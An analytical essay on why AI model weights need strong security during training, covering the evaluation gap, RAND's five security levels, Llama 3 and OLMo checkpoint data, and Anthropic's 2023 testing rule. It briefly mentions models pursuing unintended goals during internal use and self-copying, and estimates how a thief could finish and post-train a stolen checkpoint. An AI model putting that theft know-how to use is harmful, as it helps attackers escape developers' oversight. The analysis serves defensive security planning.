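# Why model weights need protection before capability evaluations can run

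## What a training run produces, and when anyone tests it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts while the model learns from data. The weights of the largest language models fill terabytes and contain nearly everything the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy, and enough hardware to run it, can use the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimates that someone who has the weights can generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for half a cent or less. The report also counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

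Several AI companies have published policies that match a model's protection to the harm it could do. They assess that harm with capability evaluations, which test whether the model can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. But the weights exist from the first days of training and the results usually come much later, so for weeks or months the developer holds the weights without knowing how much protection they need.

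### From the first checkpoint to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text (and often images or sound) from an enormous amount of data. This takes weeks or months on thousands of processors. Machines fail during a run that long, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints (some companies say "snapshots"), and restart from the last good one. Once the first checkpoint is saved, there is a file to steal, though the earliest ones are worth little. RAND lists model training among the environments in which weights need protection, alongside the research environment, internal use, the online interface that serves customers, and installations run by other organisations.

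Next comes post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful outputs. This stage produces more checkpoints and variants, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which the developer's own testers need and which would also be very useful to a thief. Staff then start to work with the model, evaluators test it, and the company decides whether to release it. In practice, these stages overlap considerably.

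Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, gives dates for one such sequence. Early signs during training suggested that the model was very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before opening an early version to widespread staff use on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April, the company published its findings and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally.

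Thieves could have stolen some version of these weights from the first checkpoint onward, well before 24 February. The first informative signs came during training, but they were preliminary. The considered results were public 42 days after internal use began. The 24-hour review did not close this gap, because it assessed whether the model might damage Anthropic's internal systems, not how well the company should guard the model against outsiders.

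The time between the moment a checkpoint exists and the moment its developer knows the evaluation result is the evaluation gap. For Mythos Preview the 42 days are only a rough reading of it, since the early version must have existed before staff received it and Anthropic must have known its results before it published them. (The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the same two words for something else. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, an "evaluation gap" there means that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.)

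### Why the results come late

A model may score zero on a dangerous task because it cannot do the task or because the testers failed to get it to. Ruling out the second explanation requires elicitation, which is the fine-tuning, prompting and tool-building that bring out what a model can do. For its automated tests of biological and chemical risk, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview various tools and software for using them, studied the failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, and tried again. It removed the safeguards where refusals would have interfered with a test, ran the tests on several snapshots of the model, and reported the highest score from any of them.

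Much of the evidence also came from people, who take longer than automated tests. Experts questioned the model at length and compared its help with that of human specialists. In an uplift trial, which measures how much further people get with a model's help, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic assessed the feasibility of their plans. Every plan had critical shortcomings. That finding, which no automated test could have supplied, helped Anthropic conclude that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

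Because such trials take so long, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. It then compared automated scores across snapshots and judged that the earlier one's risk-relevant capabilities were comparable to the final model's. This is a sensible way to shorten the evaluation gap, but it only works if differences in capability still show up in the automated scores. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most objective evaluations, meaning that it scores near the top, so two snapshots may get similar scores despite differing in capability. The company also found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

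Testing earlier can make a model look weaker than it is. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so when asked for a laboratory procedure, it may well produce a list of further questions, as a web page might. A low score at that stage partly reflects how little post-training the model has had, and a thief with the right skills could do the rest. The problem has probably grown, because improvements in capability now come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the same international report. So although an alarming score on an early checkpoint is good evidence of danger, evaluators can infer little from a reassuring one about what the same weights could do after a few more weeks of post-training.

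### Effective compute

No developer can run full elicitation and expert trials on every checkpoint, so it needs a rule for when to test. The natural measure to use is training computation, because the developer can plan it beforehand and track it during the run. But better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations, so two runs that use equal computation a year apart may produce very different models.

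Effective compute corrects for this. It is training computation multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the methods:

effective compute = computation used × efficiency relative to a baseline method

If a new method needs half the computation of the old one for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁵ operations with the old one. If methods improve steadily, so that the computation needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, the efficiency factor after *t* months is 2^(t/h). With an illustrative halving time of eight months, the factor is multiplied by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. A developer that bought no new processors would still nearly triple its effective compute each year.

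*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the improvements behind that factor algorithmic insights. These are techniques and design know-how that are held in source code, documents and people's heads, and they can sometimes leak in a brief conversation. They make effective compute hard to measure, because someone has to estimate how much each improvement is worth. Developers have used the measure anyway. Anthropic's 2023 rule, for example, was to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

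### Five levels of protection

RAND defined five security levels by the kinds of attacker each should stop, because "strong security" means little unless the attacker is specified. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

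| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who spray untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Industry best practice throughout; weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
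| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

None of these security levels is a guarantee. An SL3 system can "likely" stop the attackers SL3 covers, and an SL5 system could plausibly be said to stop most of the attackers SL5 covers. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters especially during training, because SL2 doesn't account for insiders, and a training run gives many insiders a reason to access the weights.

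The experts agreed far more on the lower levels than on the upper ones. Their opinions on what it takes to stop states ranged from believing the SL3 measures would suffice against everybody to believing no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The contents of SL4 and SL5 are best read as a considered average of conflicting opinions.

RAND judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent security measures within about a year if they made them a priority. These measures include gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and starting an insider-threat programme. RAND estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers would take "significant time (e.g., five years)". Those include special hardware that lets a model answer queries without exposing its weights, and completely isolated networks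 for training and research. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible to achieve, and expected that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

The five-year figure is an example of the order of magnitude, and nobody has yet timed a company moving from one end of the scale to the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also thinks in years. It calls for two to three years of coordinated work across the US government to keep SL5 available as an option, covering hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and establishing themselves at SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no public statement confirms it.

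### Two delays that are easy to confuse

The evaluation gap is how long a checkpoint exists before anyone knows what it can do. The security lead time is how long a developer needs to put a higher level of security in place after deciding to. A hypothetical example shows why closing the evaluation gap might hardly help, though people often discuss it as if that would solve the problem.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory protects its weights at SL2 and needs twelve months to reach SL3. It starts pretraining on 1 January, finishes on 30 April, and completes post-training on 30 June. On 31 July its evaluators report that the finished model is dangerous enough to need SL3, so the evaluation gap for the finished checkpoint is one month. If the laboratory starts its security work that day, it reaches SL3 on 31 July of the following year. By then the finished weights have been inadequately protected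 for thirteen months, and the laboratory has known this for twelve of them. Instant test results would have shortened that period by only one month.

More generally, let *L* be the security lead time and *G* the evaluation gap. If a developer waits for the evaluation result before starting security work, the weights are under-protected for *G* + *L*. If it starts *s* months before the dangerous checkpoint exists, they are under-protected for *L* − *s*, or not at all if *s* ≥ *L*. To have SL3 ready on 30 June, the laboratory in the example had to begin on 30 June of the previous year, six months before pretraining. With a lead time of five years, it would have had to begin four and a half years before pretraining. In either case it would have had no model to test, so it would have had to act on a forecast.

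Whether slow testing or unfinished security work causes more of the exposure depends on how much of the security work the company did in advance. A company that has already installed most of a level's security measures may need only a few weeks to finish, in which case slow testing accounts for most of the exposure.

### Storage as a source of risk

Halting a training run when an early test looks bad, and keeping the model off the market while building defences, is a less effective way for a developer to avoid these problems than it sounds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, explains why in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

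METR criticizes the practice of concentrating safety checks just before public release. That practice suits products such as cars, toys and medical devices, whose main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can do harm before release if employees misuse it, if it pursues unintended goals during internal use, or if someone steals it. A pre-release test comes too late to prevent these harms if the model has already been stored or used internally for months. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment.

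As METR points out in a footnote, the three dangers differ in how easily a developer can end them. A developer can end misuse by customers by taking the model off its public interface, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Stopping training does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist and can be stolen "even if no further training occurs". METR therefore asks developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to secure the weights they have before they build more powerful ones. It still wants them to test before release, which it regards as probably necessary but insufficient on its own.

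The danger also does not fade quickly as newer models overtake the stolen one. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, made this point in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For a country that wants the best model for economic advantage, a stolen copy loses some of its value over time, but someone who wants to do one terrible thing with it will care little that the developer has a better model a few months later.

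METR argues from logic and doesn't estimate how likely theft is. It also overlooks that an idle model is easier to protect than one in use. A developer can disconnect an idle model and lock it away, while RAND considered it infeasible in 2024 to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Halting a run and isolating its checkpoints would therefore remove part of the risk. But the developer would have to isolate every copy, including those researchers made for their own experiments, and couldn't use a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies would leave a model unused for the year or more that better security might take.

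### The cost of acting early

Developers could respond to late testing and slow security work by building strong security first, but RAND acknowledges that cost and effort rise steeply from one security level to the next. SL4 requires considerably more sacrifice of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and SL5 requires strict limits on how anyone interacts with the weights, as well as new thinking about how to build data centres. The experts disagreed about the measures that would slow research and collaboration most. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which introduces a group working towards SL5, also treats productivity and national competitiveness as things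 to preserve in the process.

The expense may also be wasted. The model may prove harmless when it is finally tested, or its dangerous abilities may already be available in a model that anyone can download, in which case securing this copy protects nobody. A company that slows its researchers for a year over a danger that never appears falls behind competitors that didn't slow theirs, and those competitors may be less careful in other ways too. This is a serious objection to requiring SL4 or SL5 for every training run.

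This objection has less force against starting the slow work early, because the slowest measures are only partly the same as the ones that most irritate researchers. Designing secure hardware or planning an isolated facility takes years and costs money, but it hardly disturbs researchers until the equipment goes into service. Cutting the access list disturbs them at once, but a company can do it fairly quickly. RAND suggests that much of the conflict over access would ease if staff worked with the weights through restricted interfaces that let them run experiments without being able to copy the file. It generally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next, but says those that must climb several levels within a few years should identify the measures that can't be hurried and start them alongside the simpler ones. RAND also raises the possibility of applying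 security by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet, which in a training run would cover every checkpoint until its results came in.

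## Llama 3 and OLMo: what a half-trained model is worth to a thief

Protecting every checkpoint until its test results arrive makes sense only if a checkpoint from the middle of a training run is worth stealing. The companies with the most capable models publish almost nothing about unfinished ones. But Meta described in some detail how it trained Llama 3, its 2024 model with 405 billion parameters (individual weights), and several smaller projects have released intermediate checkpoints that anyone can test.

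### How many copies, and how large

Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 processors working in sync, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining, or about one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and changes to data or settings. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta saved checkpoints for recovery and debugging, and worked on saving them more often so that each failure would destroy less work.

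Meta's other figures let us estimate the longest possible interval between saves. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so Meta lost at most 130 hours of the 54 days. That is less than 19 minutes per unexpected interruption, including the restart. On average, a failure destroys half the work done between two saves, so the interval must have been under 40 minutes or so, and Meta must have saved at least two thousand checkpoints in that period.

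Other developers have saved even more often. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), Google's PaLM run took a snapshot in memory every 10 minutes and wrote full copies to storage less often. The cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) typically saved every 5 minutes. Larger clusters have more reason to save often because they fail more often. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, one H100, the processor Meta used, fails about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 has a failure every 3 hours, and a cluster of a million has one every 3 minutes.

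Engineers overwrite most of these copies with newer ones, but developers have good reasons to keep some. Meta produced its final pretrained model by averaging several late checkpoints, so towards the end it held several nearly finished copies at once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, kept its intermediate checkpoints and released all of them.

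One copy of Llama 3 is easy to size. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format, and 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB. A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger, because it also has to hold the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Meta used a common optimizer called AdamW. For every parameter it keeps a running average of recent adjustments and another of their squares, which tell it how far to move that parameter next. In the usual arrangement each average takes 4 bytes, and a more precise copy of the parameter takes another 4:

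405 billion × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes ≈ 4.9 TB

A full checkpoint is six times the size of the weights alone. That is about 300 MB for each of 16,384 processors, which is within the range of 1 MB to 4 GB per processor that Meta gives. Meta's storage system could write 2 TB per second and had a capacity of 240 petabytes, enough for nearly 50,000 such checkpoints, so Meta had little need to delete them to free up space.

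A thief doesn't need most of this data. Running the model takes only the weights, and even continuing to train it may not require the optimizer state. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) found in experiments that starting the last phase of training with a blank optimizer state made results only slightly worse for the best-performing schedules. For security measures such as limits on how much data can leave a developer's network, the relevant size is therefore 810 GB rather than 4.9 TB.

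### Ability at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the run

The most useful recent record of a model's scores during training is *ZGCM-1* (2026), from Zhongguancun Academy in China. The developers trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens of general pretraining. They tested the raw model near the start, after 24% and 60% of those tokens, and at the end.

Raw scores on multiple-choice tests overstate an early checkpoint's ability, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. The last two columns below correct for this by showing the share of the final ability already present, calculated as (score − guessing) / (final score − guessing), where guessing is 25% for the first two tests and zero for the rest.

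| Test | Near the start | At 24% | At 60% | At the end | Share present at 24% | Share present at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 68% | 93% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 61% | 88% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 65% | 97% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 65% | 84% |
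| Minerva Math (harder maths) | 6.8 | 20.4 | 32.8 | 38.4 | 53% | 85% |
| GSM-Symbolic (GSM8K with names and numbers changed) | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 40% | 77% |

About a quarter of the way through training, the model had between 40% and 68% of its eventual ability on these tests. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives estimates of 67% to 88% at the halfway mark and 86% to 98% at three quarters. These estimates are probably slightly low, since most of the scores climb fast at first and then level off.

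The model gained knowledge early, and improved at programming and harder maths later. GSM-Symbolic shows this most clearly, because it changes the names and numbers in its problems so that a model can't rely on memorised answers. The later gains came partly because the developers switched at the 24% mark to a second data mix with more code and mathematics and new examples of worked reasoning. Other developers do the same (Meta also increased the share of mathematical text during the Llama 3 run), so a thief should expect this pattern in other models.

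The result is different if "final" means the end of mid-training, a stage that many developers now place between general pretraining and post-training. ZGCM-1's mid-training used 600 billion tokens, about an eighth of the combined total, and concentrated on reasoning, instructions and records of models using tools. To track progress during this stage, the developers gave each checkpoint the same quick fine-tuning before testing it. Scores rose from 35.8% to 74.1% on MATH-500 (competition maths), from 43.3% to 73.8% on a stricter version of HumanEval, and from 29.6% to 72.6% on a test of following instructions precisely. Someone who stole the model just before mid-training would therefore have a model that had completed about seven eighths of its training but, after the same fine-tuning, scored only about half as well on MATH-500 as the final checkpoint.

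This comparison isn't quite fair to the earlier checkpoint. The final model got three passes of fine-tuning instead of two, and the quick fine-tuning seems to have hurt the earlier model, which scored 44.2% on MMLU with it and 59.5% without it. But the gains in maths and code are so large that an extra pass is unlikely to explain most of them.

Small score differences between single checkpoints mean little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that MMLU scores move by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint to the next, and on another test the researchers had to average five consecutive checkpoints to separate two models. A later checkpoint can also be worse than an earlier one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on tasks where a memorised habit conflicts with the pattern in the prompt, such as classifying reviews when the examples have the labels "positive"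 and "negative" swapped. The Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did consistently better on such tasks after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. The researchers picked those two checkpoints for the comparison, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Still, a thief doesn't need the newest file, and testing one checkpoint is an imperfect guide to how nearby ones perform.

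These benchmarks test school science and short programs, not dangerous abilities, and the models are far smaller than the ones developers worry about, so extending the pattern to dangerous abilities is a guess. If it holds, a model would have most of the factual knowledge behind help with biological weapons by the middle of a training run. Its ability to break into computer networks, which takes programming and long sequences of actions, would depend more on the late stages.

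### Finishing the model with a short final phase

Mid-run scores also understate what the weights can do, because of the learning rate, which sets how much the optimizer adjusts the weights at each step. Developers keep it high for most of a run so that the model learns quickly, but large steps keep the weights jumping around a good setting without settling into it. Near the end, developers reduce the rate towards zero, which is called decay (or cooldown), and the scores rise as the weights settle.

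Llama 3 followed the older practice of planning the whole learning-rate schedule in advance. The rate rose to a peak and then fell along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that peak. Halfway through the schedule it was still at about half its peak, so a checkpoint from that point had not settled. Many newer runs instead hold the rate constant and lower it only in a short final phase. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), about a Tamil language model, explains that this way the developers don't have to fix the length of the run beforehand, because a short decay can finish any checkpoint from the constant phase. Anyone who stole such a checkpoint could finish it the same way.

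*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared the two schedules on a model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The average benchmark score was practically the same, at 46.26 with a full cosine schedule and 46.20 with a constant rate and a decay over the last 20% of the run. The paper also tested the model at points on a straight line between its weights before and after the decay, and its errors fell smoothly along that line. So the decay seems to carry a model further into a region it has already found, which would explain why the decay can be short.

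Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment close to the thief's situation in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. They were training Japanese models on about 12 trillion tokens, and from the first phase they split off side runs that finished with a learning-rate decay at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose quickly as soon as the decay began, most of all on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Some of the mathematical ability that seems to arrive late may therefore already be in the weights, hidden by the high learning rate. An evaluator who tests a raw mid-run checkpoint would miss that ability, but a thief who has the compute to run a decay phase could bring it out.

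The size of the hidden part is hard to measure because developers usually change several things at once. Agaram's developers began the decay after 43.5 billion tokens of constant-rate training, and they introduced new data and longer texts at the same time. The model's errors dropped, but the developers caution that the curve doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Decay can bring a half-trained checkpoint up to the standard of a model that its developer planned to train for half as long, but it cannot supply what the model would have learned in the second half of the run. How much that matters varies a good deal. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares two versions of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's earlier model, each with a billion parameters. The one trained on 210 billion tokens reached 94% of the benchmark performance of the one trained on 4 trillion, 19 times as many. This figure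 understates the value of further training, because it compares raw scores and because so small a model runs out of capacity, while larger models have more left to learn in the second half. Both versions were close to guessing on MMLU and solved under 4% of GSM8K.

A half-trained frontier model is better compared with the developer's previous model, which the thief may already be able to use. Suppose a new run will use four times the effective compute of the last one. It will have matched the previous run's total after a quarter of its training and doubled it by the halfway mark. *Physics of Language Models* gives a small example of the same effect, in which a Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters and an improved architecture matched the ordinary version's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The new model will usually catch up with its predecessor somewhat later than the compute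 totals suggest, because a large model stopped early uses compute less efficiently than a smaller one trained to completion. Still, if the new run is a big enough step up, its half-trained checkpoint can be the strongest pretrained model in existence.

### What the thief still has to supply

A thief needs hardware to run a stolen checkpoint. Llama 3's 810 GB of weights would fit in the memory of eleven H100s, with a little left for computation. A criminal group could rent that many. Finishing a half-trained copy costs much more. If a thief used decay in the same proportion as Agaram's developers, it would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, against 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the complete Llama 3 run. At the speed Meta got from its processors, a thousand H100s would need 82 days. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this would cost about $4 million, compared with some $53 million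 for the whole run. A state or a large company can easily pay this, though hiding the purchase might be harder.

The thief must then turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and works through problems. Meta did this for Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round it collected new human judgements of the model's answers and new training examples. For many prompts, it also generated 10 to 30 answers and used a second model to choose the best one. A thief who has only the weights has none of this material. More and more of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, so a mid-run checkpoint lacks a growing share of the finished model's ability. This is the best reason to think such a checkpoint is worth less today than in 2024.

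Public recipes give a thief some of what is needed to finish a half-trained model. The Allen Institute has released the post-training data and code for Olmo 3 along with the weights. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100s, including 1.5 days for mid-training, about one for training on long texts, and about nine for post-training. Someone who stole the model at the end of its main pretraining stage could have finished it in under two weeks by following the published instructions, for roughly $565,000, about a fifth of the total cost. The 56 days don't include the research behind the recipe, but a thief who copies the recipe doesn't have to repeat that research.

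Post-training recipes have improved quickly, and a thief can apply each improvement to a stolen file. An updated reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores 80.6% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The chat version of OLMo 2 at the same size scored 4.6%. Some of that difference comes from changes to pretraining and mid-training rather than post-training. Even so, weights stolen in one year may become considerably more useful in the next without any further theft. It is less clear how well a recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model would work on one many times larger, and no public experiment has given outsiders a half-trained frontier checkpoint to test this.

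Some people doubt that weights are worth much to a thief. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an admittedly hasty blog post, argues that a thief couldn't make money by selling access, because the original developer has more processors and lower costs. The weights also reveal the model's architecture but little else about how its developer made it. And if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind, a stolen one adds little. Banerjee does see "decent value" in a model that is unreleased or still in development, provided it speeds up AI research. A half-trained model may not meet that condition, because AI research depends on programming and long independent work, abilities that models acquire late in training. Banerjee also expects some thieves to want a model without safeguards, for mass surveillance or bioterrorism. Those thieves have less need of a finished model, and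 a pretrained checkpoint has few safeguards to remove.

The value of a mid-run checkpoint depends heavily on who steals it. A small criminal group would get a model that is awkward to use, though it can continue text and sometimes gets the maths right. A leading state, or a rival laboratory with a state's backing, already has the processors and post-training staff, so the theft would mainly save it the most expensive stage of training. The case for guarding unfinished weights is therefore strongest against the attackers that RAND's top two security levels address, and protection against them is the hardest to build.

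### The public record of theft

As of October 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased frontier checkpoint. In 2024, RAND counted two leaks, one certain and one arguable. They show that leading models can leak, but they are little evidence of how often anyone tries to steal an unfinished one.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time. The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, gave the intruders about 14 months of undetected access to organisations including Microsoft and several US government departments. Banerjee adds that a state would have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet about a stolen model. A developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase and so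 recognise a copy that someone else offered to the public, but this wouldn't reveal a copy that a thief ran privately.

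## Anthropic's 2023 rule: test at every fourfold rise in effective compute

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model became more dangerous than the company's security could handle. To keep that promise, it had to test models during training, which it admitted was hard. Serious tests take a long time, and a model can pass the dangerous level before anyone knows, which Anthropic called overshooting. It therefore decided to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests meant to trigger while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level.

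### What had to be ready, and when

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as one that kills thousands of people. It also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

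Each level has deployment measures, which apply to using the model, and containment measures, which apply to merely possessing it. At ASL-3, containment mostly means preventing theft. Criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. This standard is close to RAND's SL3, and Anthropic consulted the RAND team while they were still writing their report.

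Anthropic promised to have the ASL-3 containment measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, meaning before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests triggered. The deadline could therefore arrive in the middle of a training run, and its date could not be predicted. In September 2023 the company was still preparing these measures. It expected ASL-4 security, which would have to make theft prohibitively costly even for states, to take "multiple years of advance planning".

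Anthropic defined ASL-3 with theft in mind. A model counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of training, including before it was taught to refuse requests, or if post-training costing less than 1% of the full run could make it dangerous. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could almost certainly remove a model's refusals within that budget. But finishing a half-trained Llama 3 with a learning-rate decay would cost about 7% of the full run, so evaluators who kept to 1% could clear a checkpoint that a well-funded thief could still make dangerous.

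### Measuring a fourfold increase

Anthropic estimated effective compute from a model's results, mainly its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly predictably as computation grows, so a developer can plot loss against computation for an older family of models, find the new model's loss on that curve, and read off how much computation the old methods would have needed to reach it.

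Small errors in the loss cause large errors in the estimate of effective compute. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an illustrative but realistic value. A fourfold increase in effective compute then lowers the loss by only 6.7%, and a sixfold increase by 8.6%. A 1% error in the loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about 22%.

Loss can also fail to reflect important abilities. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of independent programming, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model. But effective compute had increased less than fourfold, so the new model did not trigger the full set of tests. Programming is part of both hacking and self-copying, so a jump of that size seems a good reason to test again regardless of loss.

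Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without further pretraining. The fourfold rule matters most during a training run, when effective compute grows quickly. The three-month rule covers models that have finished pretraining but whose users keep finding better ways to use them.

### Building a test that triggers early

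Anthropic intended its tests to give early warning by detecting abilities slightly below the ones it feared. It could run them in stages, starting with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice one, and continuing to the expensive tests only if the model did well. It promised some, but not full, fine-tuning of checkpoints from the middle of a training run before testing them. It said it might move to full fine-tuning of these checkpoints at higher safety levels.

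Anthropic tried to build the margin into its draft test for self-copying. The test had five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a simple worm that would spread to poorly protected machines. In another, it had to fine-tune a smaller language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday. The model got ten attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded once, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve a model that succeeded one time in ten. The test triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks.

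If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in about 7% of them has an even chance of passing any given task, and therefore of triggering the test. That setting is cautious and also affordable, since Anthropic allowed up to about $1,000 per attempt, or $50,000 for all fifty. But nothing in the design connects passing half the tasks to a factor of six in effective compute. Anthropic chose the size of the buffer before it had a way to measure it. To establish that factor, it would have needed to measure how the score rises across models of different sizes, and to know the score at which real danger begins.

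### How quickly a test has to finish

Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during a test. It didn't calculate how long the test could take, but the limit follows from the sizes of the buffer and the interval.

Suppose evaluators test a checkpoint trained with effective compute *C* and find nothing alarming. In the worst case, this checkpoint was just below the warning threshold, where the tests trigger. The next test begins at 4*C*. Training continues while the evaluators work, and by the time they report, effective compute has grown by a further factor *d*. The newest checkpoint has then had 4 × *d* × *C*. With a sixfold buffer the capability threshold, where the danger begins, is at 6*C*, so the developer avoids overshoot if 4 × *d* is at most 6, which means that *d* can be at most 1.5. For any interval *I* and buffer *B*, the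 condition is:

*I* × *d* ≤ *B*

In a run at constant speed with unchanged methods, effective compute is proportional to the time since the start. During a test that begins on day *t* and lasts *τ* days, it therefore grows by a factor of (*t* + *τ*)/*t*. Keeping this to 1.5 or less requires

*τ* ≤ *t*/2

so a test that begins on day 20 must finish within 10 days, and one that begins on day 60 within 30. The early tests have the tightest deadlines, because each day of training adds proportionally more when there has been little training so far.

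A month is a realistic length for a thorough test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the same document, says that testing and the resulting decision should ideally be finished "within about a month" of reaching the fourfold mark. A 30-day test stays within the sixfold limit only if it begins on day 60 or later. If it begins on day 22.5, effective compute grows by a further factor of 2.33 before the result arrives, for a total rise of 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3, well above the limit of 6. The developer would have to stop training during the test, run a quicker test, or start testing sooner.

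### A 90-day run

For example, a 90-day pretraining run that ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested would match that model's compute after 5.6 days. The fourfold rule would require a test on day 22.5, which must finish within 11 days to stay inside the buffer. The next test would not be due until the run ends, 67.5 days after the first began.

If a training run lasts *T* days and ends on a test, the last interval between tests is *T* × (1 − 1/*I*) days, where *I* is the factor by which effective compute grows between tests. For a 90-day run, that interval is 45 days with a test at every doubling, which Anthropic suggested it might need at higher safety levels and OpenAI later adopted. It is 75 days with a test at every sixfold increase, Google DeepMind's original choice.

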